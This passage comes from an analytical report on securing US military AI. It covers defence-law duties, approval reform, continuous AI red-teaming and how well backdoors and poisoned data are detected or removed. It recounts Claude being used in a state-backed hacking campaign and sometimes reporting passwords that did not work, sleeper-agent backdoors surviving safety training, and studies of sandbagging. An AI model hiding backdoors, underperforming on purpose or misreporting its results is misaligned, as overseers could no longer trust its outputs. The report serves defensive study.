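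The first, the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), orders the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover a system's whole life cycle, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, adopt industry-recognised frameworks, and include staff training. It must also address seven named threats, including model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", meaning model files that run code. Data poisoning is not on the list, though the Pentagon could treat it as a supply-chain attack.

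The section also orders a review of current practice and a report to the armed services committees. The report must cover gaps, the risk from unauthorised AI software and foreign models, and whether the Pentagon needs more money or legal powers.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then change its contract rules so that contractors have to follow it. The section does name data poisoning, as well as insider threats. Its definition of AI expressly includes model weights and the data used in development, so its scope is clearer than that of Instruction 8430.01. A labelling contractor for the drone office might well fall under it.

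Congress requires that, as far as possible, the section 1513 framework for contractors draw on NIST's security publications and work as an "extension or augmentation" of the Pentagon's existing frameworks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes this requirement to section 1512, but the statute applies it to the section 1513 framework.

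U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to develop a standard way to assess the models themselves, including performance standards, documentation, test procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then use it on every "major" AI system. A system is major if it is in operational use, has at least 500 users a year, and is part of an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. If only 60 analysts use the drone model, it doesn't qualify, however much depends on its answers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems might have few users.

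| Deadline | Duty | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Develop and implement the AI security policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on the Pentagon's AI security practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in each field | 1533 |
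| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the contractor framework itself.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has met the two section 1512 deadlines. Three weeks before the August report was due, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still to come, and neither the report nor the policy seems to have become public since. That is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the section does not require the Pentagon to publish either. Instruction 8430.01 took effect at about the right time to be that policy, but its statement of purpose cites other authorities and it covers software in general.

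Congress named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for checking contractors' security, as one of the frameworks the contractor framework should build on. But in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to start in November, and began a review aimed at reducing the burden on companies.

### The cost in paperwork

The tailoring guide already has a long list of controls for models. Adding golden datasets, training records and extra approvals to a process that can take months would probably make it take longer.

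Much of the new evidence, however, does not have to be written by hand. A modern processor can hash roughly a gigabyte a second, so hashing ten terabytes of footage would take about three hours even without splitting up the work, and signing a record takes a fraction of a second. Instruction 8430.01 requires assessors to use the machine-readable evidence on components and builds when they check controls, in line with the Assess Only process. A signed training record could therefore replace several pages of written description that would be out of date a month later.

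This depends on assessors accepting the same formats. The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* reports that companies the Pentagon asked about secure software were overwhelmingly willing to supply bills of materials. But they worried about the lack of consistent methods for attestation, the formal statement that a company has followed a set of practices. If each AO wants a different form, automation saves much less time.

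Manual work is harder to justify when speed matters. Someone has to verify the golden dataset and keep it current as the terrain changes. Two approvals for every monthly model come to 72 over a three-year ATO, and people who sign that often may stop reading what they approve. Zhang and colleagues concede that inexperienced organisations may find eight roles and all the procedures overwhelming. Small teams may have to merge roles, which weakens the separation meant to stop a dishonest insider. For an office of ten people, separated labelling rights, hashes and signed training records would probably be a better start than the full framework.

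Under section 1513, Congress requires the Pentagon to weigh any slowdown in AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that officials will do this even-handedly, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins". According to an article in Lawfare, the Pentagon has also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down, and the section 1533 assessments may end up less focused on safety than the law implies. The timetable also suggests that speed will take priority. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its buying procedures so that it can bring in the most advanced models quickly, while the framework for assessing models is not due until June 2027.

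## Fourth view: replace the approval gate

A fuller file helps only if its readers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Carroll doubts that many can. A good assessor has to understand the technology, the threats to it, the mission and the RMF, and few people know all four. Some assessors have asked cloud teams for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud. An assessor who has never trained a model could confirm that the drone office has a written labelling policy without noticing that one contractor can overwrite every label. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater", meaning completed checklists that leave the real risks unexamined.

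People who share this doubt want to shrink the review, bypass it or move it to a later stage.

### A short public list, then presumed acceptance

Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, would keep the ATO for a system's first use but tie it to a short list of critical controls. Government organisations would publish these lists, along with the kinds of system each AO may authorise. The drone office could then copy the list into its labelling contract, so contractors would know the requirements before bidding. Once the office had met the critical controls, its AO would stop treating the several hundred others as a checklist and rely on continuous attack testing instead.

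Carroll argues that publishing the list need not help an enemy, citing the principle from cryptography that a good cipher stays secure even if everyone knows how it works, provided the key is secret. The office can likewise announce that it checks signatures on model files without revealing its signing key. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an attacker who reads a short list also learns which controls programmes are likely to neglect.

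Carroll's other big change, a "presumption of adequacy", would make one valid ATO from any military or intelligence AO enough for every service, if the system belonged to a defined class and met the critical controls. Instruction 8430.01 already tells AOs to accept each other's standard evidence, but each AO still makes a separate decision. Under Carroll's proposal, if the Air Force approved the drone detector, the Army could field it without a second ATO. An AO who objected would have to lobby to put the system on a "no list" of exceptions.

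To make evidence easier to reuse, Carroll wants all ATO documents written in OSCAL, a machine-readable format from NIST. Carroll rejects letting each AO keep their own forms and using AI to translate between them, because translations become less accurate as the forms diverge.

Carroll rates presumed acceptance as easy to introduce and continuous attack testing as hard, but says that presumed acceptance depends heavily on the testing. A department in a hurry could introduce only presumed acceptance and let systems spread across the services without attack testing.

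### How continuous attack testing would work

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Skilled human red teams are scarce, and even the cATO criteria require an outside test only once a year after the first. Carroll wants AI agents to attack systems continuously and without warning, from early development until the end of service.

In the drone office, engineers might start by giving an agent a copy of the training platform and forbidding it to touch anything else. The agent lists the platform's accounts, services and software versions, then looks for a way to reach something valuable, such as the labels. Suppose a flaw in a web dashboard exposes a service account's password, and the account can change labels although it only needs to read them. A scanner might rate the flaw as minor and miss the excessive permission. The agent uses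 both, alters one dummy label to prove the route works, and logs every step. After an engineer closes the route, the agent tries again to check the repair.

The office would repeat the tests after each release and whenever it learned of a new threat. Carroll proposes an "AI reciprocity agent" that would watch the government's separate stores of security assessments for new threats. If someone found a flaw in the cloud the drone office uses, this agent would pass the report to the office's attack agent, which would work out whether the flaw affected the office.

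The programme manager and the contractor would use the findings to decide what to repair first. The AO and the chief information officer would see the same findings and could step in if the programme ignored a serious one. Carroll suggests bonuses for contractors who respond quickly, automatic removal of systems whose owners leave known flaws unrepaired, and security report cards that follow managers and companies from one programme to the next. AOs and chief information officers would have to decide how long a programme may take to make a repair, and that limit would in practice determine how much risk the government accepts.

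Compliance staff would retrain to check the agents' work. Programmes would pay for the agents through a fixed percentage of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates, and Congress would have to provide the money.

### What AI attackers can already do

Carroll reports no trial of continuous AI red teaming on a military system, but there is good evidence elsewhere that AI can find and exploit flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The contest tested work on source code, which is easier to repeat and score than breaking into a live network.

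Attacks by criminals and spies have provided evidence about live networks. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group broke into only a few. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so a defender using such an agent would need to check its findings. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved an AI agent. The Army plans a more cautious use of the same ability in Project Gatekeeper, where OpenAI's models would examine vendors' code.

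A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that there are none. If the agent finds nothing in March, it may have missed something. The drone office could measure how well the agent finds weaknesses by planting known ones, as DARPA did, and counting how many it finds. An AO would learn more from that score than from a report that the agent found nothing.

The agent would probably miss some attacks on the drone model. It can't test whether a labeller would take a bribe, and it would struggle to guess the trigger for a backdoor. A patch of ten by ten squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. There are better ways to search for triggers than guessing, but the office would still need separate permissions for labelling and approval. Under Carroll's reform, that separation would remain only if the AO put it on the critical list.

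### A faster route for urgent needs

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, proposed a narrower change years earlier. *Recommendations for Improving Agility in Risk Management for Urgent and Emerging Capability* (Odell, DePuy and colleagues, 2017) describes equipment that commanders needed urgently. Approving the request took 14 days, and buying, developing and testing the equipment took 72. The RMF took more than 210. The team produced a 600-page package, which came back for rework three times, once because of a formatting change. The process cost an estimated six times as much as the equipment, and the first ATO covered a single installation.

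The institute's team recommended an "off-ramp" from the usual decision and review for urgent capabilities, though every system would still need an ATO. The programme would send the package to both the AO and a senior Pentagon risk committee. If the AO didn't decide within four weeks of receiving it, the committee could decide instead. A programme that needed equipment only briefly could go straight to the committee for a temporary ATO, which the AO would have to accept. If the need proved lasting, the programme would have to meet the AO's ordinary requirements. Odell and colleagues admit that many systems stay in use after a temporary ATO expires, so the fast route could easily become permanent.

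They also wanted a shorter list of controls for systems in the field. Their candidates for removal or change include emergency lighting, visitor records and protection against water damage, which are hard to justify for a device in a soldier's backpack. But they also include rules on how long to keep audit records, and without those records the drone office could not find out who had mislabelled the missile launchers. The value of a shorter list therefore depends on how well people judge which controls to remove or change.

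The team concluded that the Pentagon could make all these changes without a new law.

### Liability after the fact

In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Michael Bloomberg, made a more radical proposal. *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* recommends letting companies new to defence compete on performance, innovation and price without first completing a long series of compliance steps. The Pentagon would bring them up to standard gradually and "nail vendors with liability on the back-end if something bad happens". The board expected this to attract more competitors and lower costs, and cited the European Union as a place where advance approval had stifled competition.

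Carroll describes this as skipping compliance before authorisation entirely, but the Defense Innovation Board's original recommendation is less consistent. It also asks for deadlines on ATO applications, a senior group to track how long approvals take, and wider use of cATOs. It calls for the Pentagon to adopt FedRAMP's requirements for unclassified data, which apply before a product goes into use. All of this assumes that somebody will continue to grant ATOs, so the board seems to have wanted a much lighter gate rather than none.

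Carroll objects that a fine can't make up for leaked secrets or lost lives. A start-up with little money also can't pay for serious damage, and start-ups are among the companies the board wanted to attract. Proving fault would be difficult too. If the drone model missed a column of tanks, its supplier could blame the office's labels, and the office could blame the supplier's borrowed model. A court would need the signed training records that supporters of MLSecOps want, so making suppliers liable would not remove the need to keep evidence from the start.

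Carroll accepts part of the board's reasoning for systems that already have a first ATO. If engineers can update software in the field, repairing a flaw later may be less dangerous than withholding the software from troops who need it.

### Britain's Secure by Design

Britain has already given up its equivalent of the ATO. Specialists called accreditors used to assess military systems and accredit them. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence began replacing this with Secure by Design, which requires programmes to consider security from the start and manage the risk for as long as a system is in use.

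The senior responsible owner, the official accountable for delivering a programme, now shares ownership of its cyber risk with the people who own and build the capability. The programme team receives no certificate marking the work as finished. It keeps its own assessment up to date and must be able to show that its controls work.

A British owner therefore answers for both delays and breaches, whereas in the Pentagon the programme manager answers for delays and the AO for breaches. But Britain has given up the protection that this division was meant to provide. In a British version of the drone office, the official under pressure to deliver the detector by spring would also decide whether its remaining flaws were tolerable.

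Britain has an additional policy for AI, JSP 936, which the ministry published in November 2024. It covers the safe and responsible use of AI and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. A drone office would have to follow both this policy and Secure by Design.

In 2025 the ministry acknowledged that it had not yet solved several problems with Secure by Design, including how to give enough people the skills to apply it. The shortage matters because Britain no longer relies on a small group of accreditors, so every programme needs somebody who can judge its risks. Carroll complained of a similar problem with American assessors, and Britain still has it after abolishing the certificate.

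### The January 2026 memo

In the United States, the Pentagon's leaders share the impatience of this view's supporters but have not adopted their substitutes for review. In an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) orders officials to "eliminate blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs)", testing, contracting and hiring. This could mean that ATOs are themselves blockers, or that officials should remove whatever blocks people from getting them. The second reading fits better with the rest of the strategy, which assumes that ATOs will continue because it calls for "rapid ATO reciprocity". In a speech the same month, Hegseth said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

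The strategy tells the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which is supposed to meet monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. In principle, the board could excuse the drone office from much of the tailoring guide, which is only advice, and from controls that rest on department policy. It could not waive the AI security duties that Congress wrote into the 2026 defence act. The strategy doesn't require a programme to offer anything, such as an attack test, in return for a waiver.

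The Department of War also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that ATOs in all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer. The board can help individual programmes only after they get stuck. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, argues that the services need a permanent route for accepting each other's model approvals by default. This is close to Carroll's presumption of adequacy.

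### The proposed Rapid Deployment Framework

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee draft from May 2026, proposed a more permanent route. The Pentagon's chief AI officer would set up an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" to speed up the onboarding, security, authorisation, deployment and governance of AI systems on the department's shared AI platforms. The framework would keep the approval gate but make it faster, since authorisation is one of the listed steps. The drone office would benefit only if it ran its model on one of those platforms.

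The framework had not become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text for the whole defence bill. The House also released a version, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### Risks that come with the replacement

Carroll's reciprocity agent would need access to reports of weaknesses from across the government, and anyone who broke into it could learn where many systems are vulnerable. Carroll considers this the agent's most pressing danger and proposes several safeguards. A joint military, intelligence and civilian task force would audit the agent. The shared data would disguise the names of systems and units, and a person would review anything before it left the store. Testers would also attack the agent. The government would start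 with unclassified, low-impact systems and expand only if the benefits outweighed the risks.

Disguising names may not achieve much, because anyone who knew the field would recognise the office from a report about a vehicle detector trained on drone footage. The House Armed Services Committee draft includes a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, which could create a similar target even without Carroll's agent.

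People may also trust the attack agents too much. Carroll warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, and of staff who gradually stop thinking for themselves. The reply is that assessors already lean on checklists for technology they don't understand. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that AI agents would do better. Planting known flaws in a system would allow a real comparison, especially if human assessors reviewed it too.

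An agent that can break into a system can also damage it, and Carroll wants skilled staff to build guardrails that keep agents from harming the systems they test. Running the agent on a copy of the platform reduces the danger, but a copy lacks the real users, with their reused passwords and forgotten accounts. The office would eventually have to let the agent into the live system to learn how well that system withstands attack.

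The most difficult objection is that engineers can repair a flaw in an afternoon but can't recover footage or model weights that an enemy has already copied. Presumed acceptance makes this worse, because a flaw that the first AO missed would spread to every service that fielded the system.

Carroll's answer is the no list, which could include satellites for nuclear command and control, piloted next-generation fighters, nuclear submarines and old systems that nobody has modernised. Carroll would also permanently keep nuclear command and control away from the reciprocity agent. These exclusions cover the systems whose failure would be most catastrophic, but they are mostly types of platform, while the harm from a leak depends on the data. Carroll's examples would not exclude the drone detector, so the Army and Navy could field it as soon as the Air Force had approved it, regardless of what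 its weights might reveal about its training footage.

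## Does a secure pipeline guarantee a sound model?

If the Army and Navy field the drone detector because the Air Force approved it, they rely on what the Air Force's AO could learn about it. Under a cATO, an AO mostly sees evidence about the pipeline, such as scan results and signatures. Supporters of MLSecOps object that this evidence could all be in order even if the model labels tanks as cars. Part of this dispute can be settled by logic, but the rest depends on how well anyone can detect poisoned data and backdoored models.

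### What integrity controls prove

The argument from a secure pipeline to a sound model has three premises:

1. The footage, the labels and the borrowed model were sound when the pipeline recorded them.
2. Nothing changed between that checkpoint and deployment.
3. Training on sound inputs produces a sound model.

Hashes and signatures support only premise 2. Let D be the dataset at the checkpoint, D′ the dataset that the training job reads, and h the hash function. If h(D′) = h(D), then for practical purposes D′ = D, so if D was poisoned, D′ is too. Version control and experiment tracking, which *Towards Secure MLOps* recommends for recording changes to data, settings and code, have the same limit.

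The office can move the checkpoint earlier, to the drone's camera. If the camera signed every frame, nobody could alter the footage on its way to the cloud without invalidating a signature. But people add the labels later, so premise 1 would still be unproven for the labels.

Supporters of cATO therefore need separate evidence for premises 1 and 3. They can get it by adding gates that inspect the data and test the model, and most supporters would accept such gates. The remaining disagreement is about how much the gates would catch.

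### Looking for poison in the data

There is little evidence on this question. The largest public research programme on backdoors, described below, mostly excluded poisoned data because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data.

The filters that Graf and colleagues simulated are a poor guide to security because they screen for bad writing, not attacks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on preference training in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to produce harmful behaviour, and simple checks for unusual data did not prevent it.

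Checking labels also misses some poisoned data. In several of the programme's tests on malware detectors, the evaluators planted backdoors without changing any labels, so a second labeller would have approved every poisoned example. Double-checking labels therefore can't establish premise 1 by itself. No public study seems to measure what share of poisoned pictures in military footage a filter would catch.

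### The TrojAI programme

Researchers know much more about inspecting finished models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. IARPA calls a backdoor a "Trojan". Its paper *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the military example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, until somebody trains it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

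The evaluators, led by a team at NIST, trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. In each round they published some models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and withheld others. Research teams then submitted detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on the withheld models with no network connection so that nobody could manually assist a detector. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard.

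The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, a program looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, usually after learning from models known to be clean or backdoored. In trigger inversion, a program adds a small pattern to ordinary pictures and adjusts it to push the model towards one particular wrong answer. If a small pattern works on nearly every picture, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it the more successful method, especially on larger models.

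They scored detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best trigger-inversion score that the report lists for each of seven of the rounds.

| Type of model and date of round | Withheld test models | Best listed AUC |
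| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The object detectors matter most to the drone office. Some of their triggers made the model miss an object. In one example, it boxed every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it. Scores of 0.96 and 0.93 are good for this problem. But a weight-analysis method that also scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round scored 0.52 in the second, barely better than guessing. An office that had chosen this method based on the first result would have had a useless scanner six months later.

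These tests were only partly blind. The teams did not know which withheld models had backdoors or what the triggers were, but they had labelled example models, sometimes a thousand or more, that the same evaluators had made in the same way. When the evaluators ran backdoor detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, one team's entry did well in its own round and poorly in the other two. Another team's later entries carried over better. The detectors were also very sensitive to details such as how long the evaluators had trained a model and at what learning rate. The office would have no labelled examples from a real attacker. It could train clean and backdoored copies of its own detector, but it would have to guess what kind of backdoor an enemy would choose.

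The perfect score for language models deserves the least weight, partly because the test used only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that catches just 61 per cent of backdoored models would still catch all six about one time in 20. The backdoors were also easy to detect, because each trigger produced the same response word for word. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on another set of models whose backdoors worked less reliably, performance varied widely and in the worst case was roughly no better than guessing. In a question-answering round, however, the same change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

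False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Models learn shortcuts from clean data, such as predicting cows wherever there is grass, and a detector can wrongly flag these shortcuts as backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans". In one exploratory test, a clean model's accuracy on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. Premise 3 can therefore fail even when nobody has attacked the model. The cause of such a weakness may matter little to the AO, because an enemy who discovers it can exploit it either way, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to decide whether to investigate the labellers.

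The final report concludes that reducing the threat is "feasible, but not simple". It recommends combining checks on data sources, model origin and inputs with monitoring in service, and having a dedicated red team or certification body test models for critical systems. It describes large language models as an unsolved problem. The largest language model in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

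### Scanners for language models

Studies since then have concentrated on language models, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers knew in advance.

In some tests, the researchers already knew the exact trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into simpler components and used these to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. This helped them understand backdoors, because the components that recognised the trigger did not always control the response. But an AO with a model from an unknown source has no triggered prompts to compare. Some tests of this kind are also very small. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one model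 and 40 responses, half of them with the known trigger.

The strongest result for detecting backdoors without knowing the trigger comes from a scanner that Microsoft (2026) announced in February for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it relies on three signs of how a trigger affects a model's internal behaviour. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a further test on six models with a more varied hidden behaviour, writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

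Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. According to the summary, the scanner is valuable as one layer of assurance but can't certify a large frontier model.

Other methods show an investigator roughly where to look for a backdoor but do not prove that one exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched a 7-billion-parameter model whose backdoor responds to a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them triggered the backdoor.

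Another approach is to monitor the model for misbehaviour instead of searching for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple classifiers, called probes, read a model's internal activity and detected approaching misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Some of the probes had been trained without examples of the trigger. This approach could suit a cATO, which already depends on monitoring. However, researchers had deliberately planted the behaviour in the models they tested, so they knew there was something to find.

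*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a good reason for caution about such results. It studies models that deliberately underperform in tests, not backdoors, but the same methodological problem applies. Several techniques looked promising after the auditors had learned which models were underperforming. According to the paper, this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

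### Removing a backdoor

If the office cannot reliably find backdoors, it might treat every borrowed model as suspect and try to clean it. Earlier experiments showed that ordinary retraining does not reliably remove backdoors, and neither does safety training, which teaches a model to behave well. In a 2024 study that Reese and colleagues summarise, hidden behaviours survived three standard forms of safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. One form sometimes hid the behaviour instead of removing it. A model can therefore pass its safety tests after such training and still contain a backdoor.

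Methods designed for removal do better. TrojAI scored them by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the attack they stop by the share of normal performance they keep:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

Here A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates (how often the trigger works) before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the corresponding accuracies on normal inputs. Suppose a painted pattern hides tanks from the drone model 90 per cent of the time. If treatment cuts that to 9 per cent and lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.947, or about 0.85. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score.

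In a test on image classifiers, deleting some of the weights left triggers working 24 per cent of the time and left clean models only 51 per cent accurate. The best method in the comparison cut the attack success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or more. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The method leaves the weights unchanged and uses a second network to compare the model's internal activity on each picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then correct anything that looks wrong. The second network was trained on 288 models, half of them backdoored, so it had already seen many similar backdoors.

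*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in more recent work, a specialised form of adversarial training improved backdoor removal when nobody knew the trigger. This training disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input. Still, no method guarantees that a backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues say this of all the techniques in their programme, and they add that treating a clean model lowers its performance with no benefit.

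### What a flagged model means

Suppose the AO has a scanner that catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. It flags the drone model. The chance that the model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are, so it need not be 90 per cent.

If 100 of 10,000 models, or 1 per cent, have backdoors, the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models, or 5 per cent. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, have backdoors. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 have backdoors, or about one in 940.

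The 1 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for military models. Changing it changes the answer a great deal:

| Models with backdoors | Flagged models that really have one | Models with a backdoor among those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 per cent | 15 per cent | 1 in 940 |
| 10 per cent | 67 per cent | 1 in 87 |

The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If Microsoft's scanner raises no false alarms, every model it flags has a backdoor. But if 1 per cent of all models have a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean ones, only about 4 per cent of flagged models would have one. The scanner's tests on 13 clean models do not rule out a false-alarm rate that high. A range of 4 to 100 per cent is too wide to be much use to an AO, and the easiest way to narrow it is to scan a few hundred more clean models.

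A 15 per cent chance of a backdoor justifies further testing, but not permanent rejection of the model. The AO should keep last month's model in service, if it passed, and order a second test that works differently. If that test is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first scanner's, a second alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 15 to about 77 per cent. However, the mistakes may well be related, since one natural shortcut could set off both tests. Meanwhile, the office can use its training records to find and check the pictures behind the suspect label.

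False alarms will be routine under monthly retraining. Even if none of the 36 or so models fielded under one ATO has a backdoor, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces nearly two alarms on average. The AO should decide how the office must respond to an alarm before the first one occurs, or staff will start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

In the 1 per cent case, passing the scan also cuts the risk of a backdoor roughly tenfold, which may be good enough for a model that sorts spare parts. But that figure applies only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor the scanner was tested on, and a capable enemy would try to use a different kind.

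### Red-teaming military AI

All of this evidence comes from laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) likewise says that most demonstrations of attacks on AI in general took place where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. As a result, DARPA says, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

Through its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, DARPA wants to build an exemplar red team that can attack AI systems under the conditions in which soldiers would use them, combining tampered data, physical objects and conventional hacking. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, says in DARPA's announcement that there is no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in the field.

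The planned targets are an uncrewed ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. This mix of sensors makes the test harder for the attackers than most laboratory work, because a painted pattern that fools an ordinary camera may do nothing to a thermal one. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA will also give the red team different amounts of information about the target, to measure how much inside knowledge helps. The results would help the drone office judge how much protection it gains from keeping the weights secret.

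AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, describes a four-month planning stage followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. The exercises include repeated tests on ground vehicles and are meant to set baseline measures for attackers and defenders. DARPA does not seem to have published any results. It may never publish the most useful ones, because a list of successful attacks on military vehicles would help an enemy.

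### What each view can claim

Supporters of cATO can claim that a secure pipeline removes whole classes of attack, including swapped weights and most tampering after the checkpoint. They can also run every scanner described here as an extra gate. But they can't treat evidence about the pipeline as evidence about the model.

Supporters of MLSecOps are right about that, but the evidence doesn't justify full confidence in their own checks. There is good evidence that detectors find familiar kinds of backdoor, much weaker evidence that they find unfamiliar ones, and hardly any that they find poisoned data. The best-supported claim is the modest one that origin records make it possible to investigate an alarm.

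People who think the existing rules are enough can point out that an AO may already demand all these tests. But the results have no obvious pass mark, and a scanner's advertised detection rate could mislead anyone who forgets the base rate. Those who would replace the gate with constant attack testing have the most to gain from SABER. Until its results are available, they have to extrapolate from attacks on software, where a successful break-in is easy to recognise. A backdoor that makes a model miss one tank in a hundred looks much like ordinary error.

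A blind trial could decide between the first two. Several offices would build vehicle detectors in pipelines that meet the cATO criteria. An independent team would secretly poison some of them through the labels, the footage or the borrowed model, using methods it chose itself. One group of assessors would see only the pipeline evidence. A second would also see the data, the model and the scanner results. If the second group caught no more poisoned models than the first, at the same rate of false alarms, pipeline evidence would be enough. The first group should do little better than chance, except where access logs revealed the attacker, so the more interesting result would be how much better the second group did.

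The trial would have to be large. Measuring a detection rate of about 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 poisoned models, and showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI ran rounds of that size with small models, so the Pentagon could run such a trial for vehicle detectors, though perhaps not for the largest language models.

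## Can a trained model reveal its training data?

Instead of poisoning the drone model, an attacker might try to extract its training footage. If the finished weights can reveal that footage, the office has to guard the model as closely as the footage itself, keeping it in an IL5 cloud and away from anyone not allowed to see the footage. If the weights reveal nothing, the office could share the model with an ally or load it onto a drone that might be shot down.

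### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. It works because models usually do slightly better on examples they were trained on. The attacker gives the model the record, notes how confident the answer is, and compares this with the confidence of a reference model that was not trained on that record. An unusually large gap suggests that the record was in the training set.

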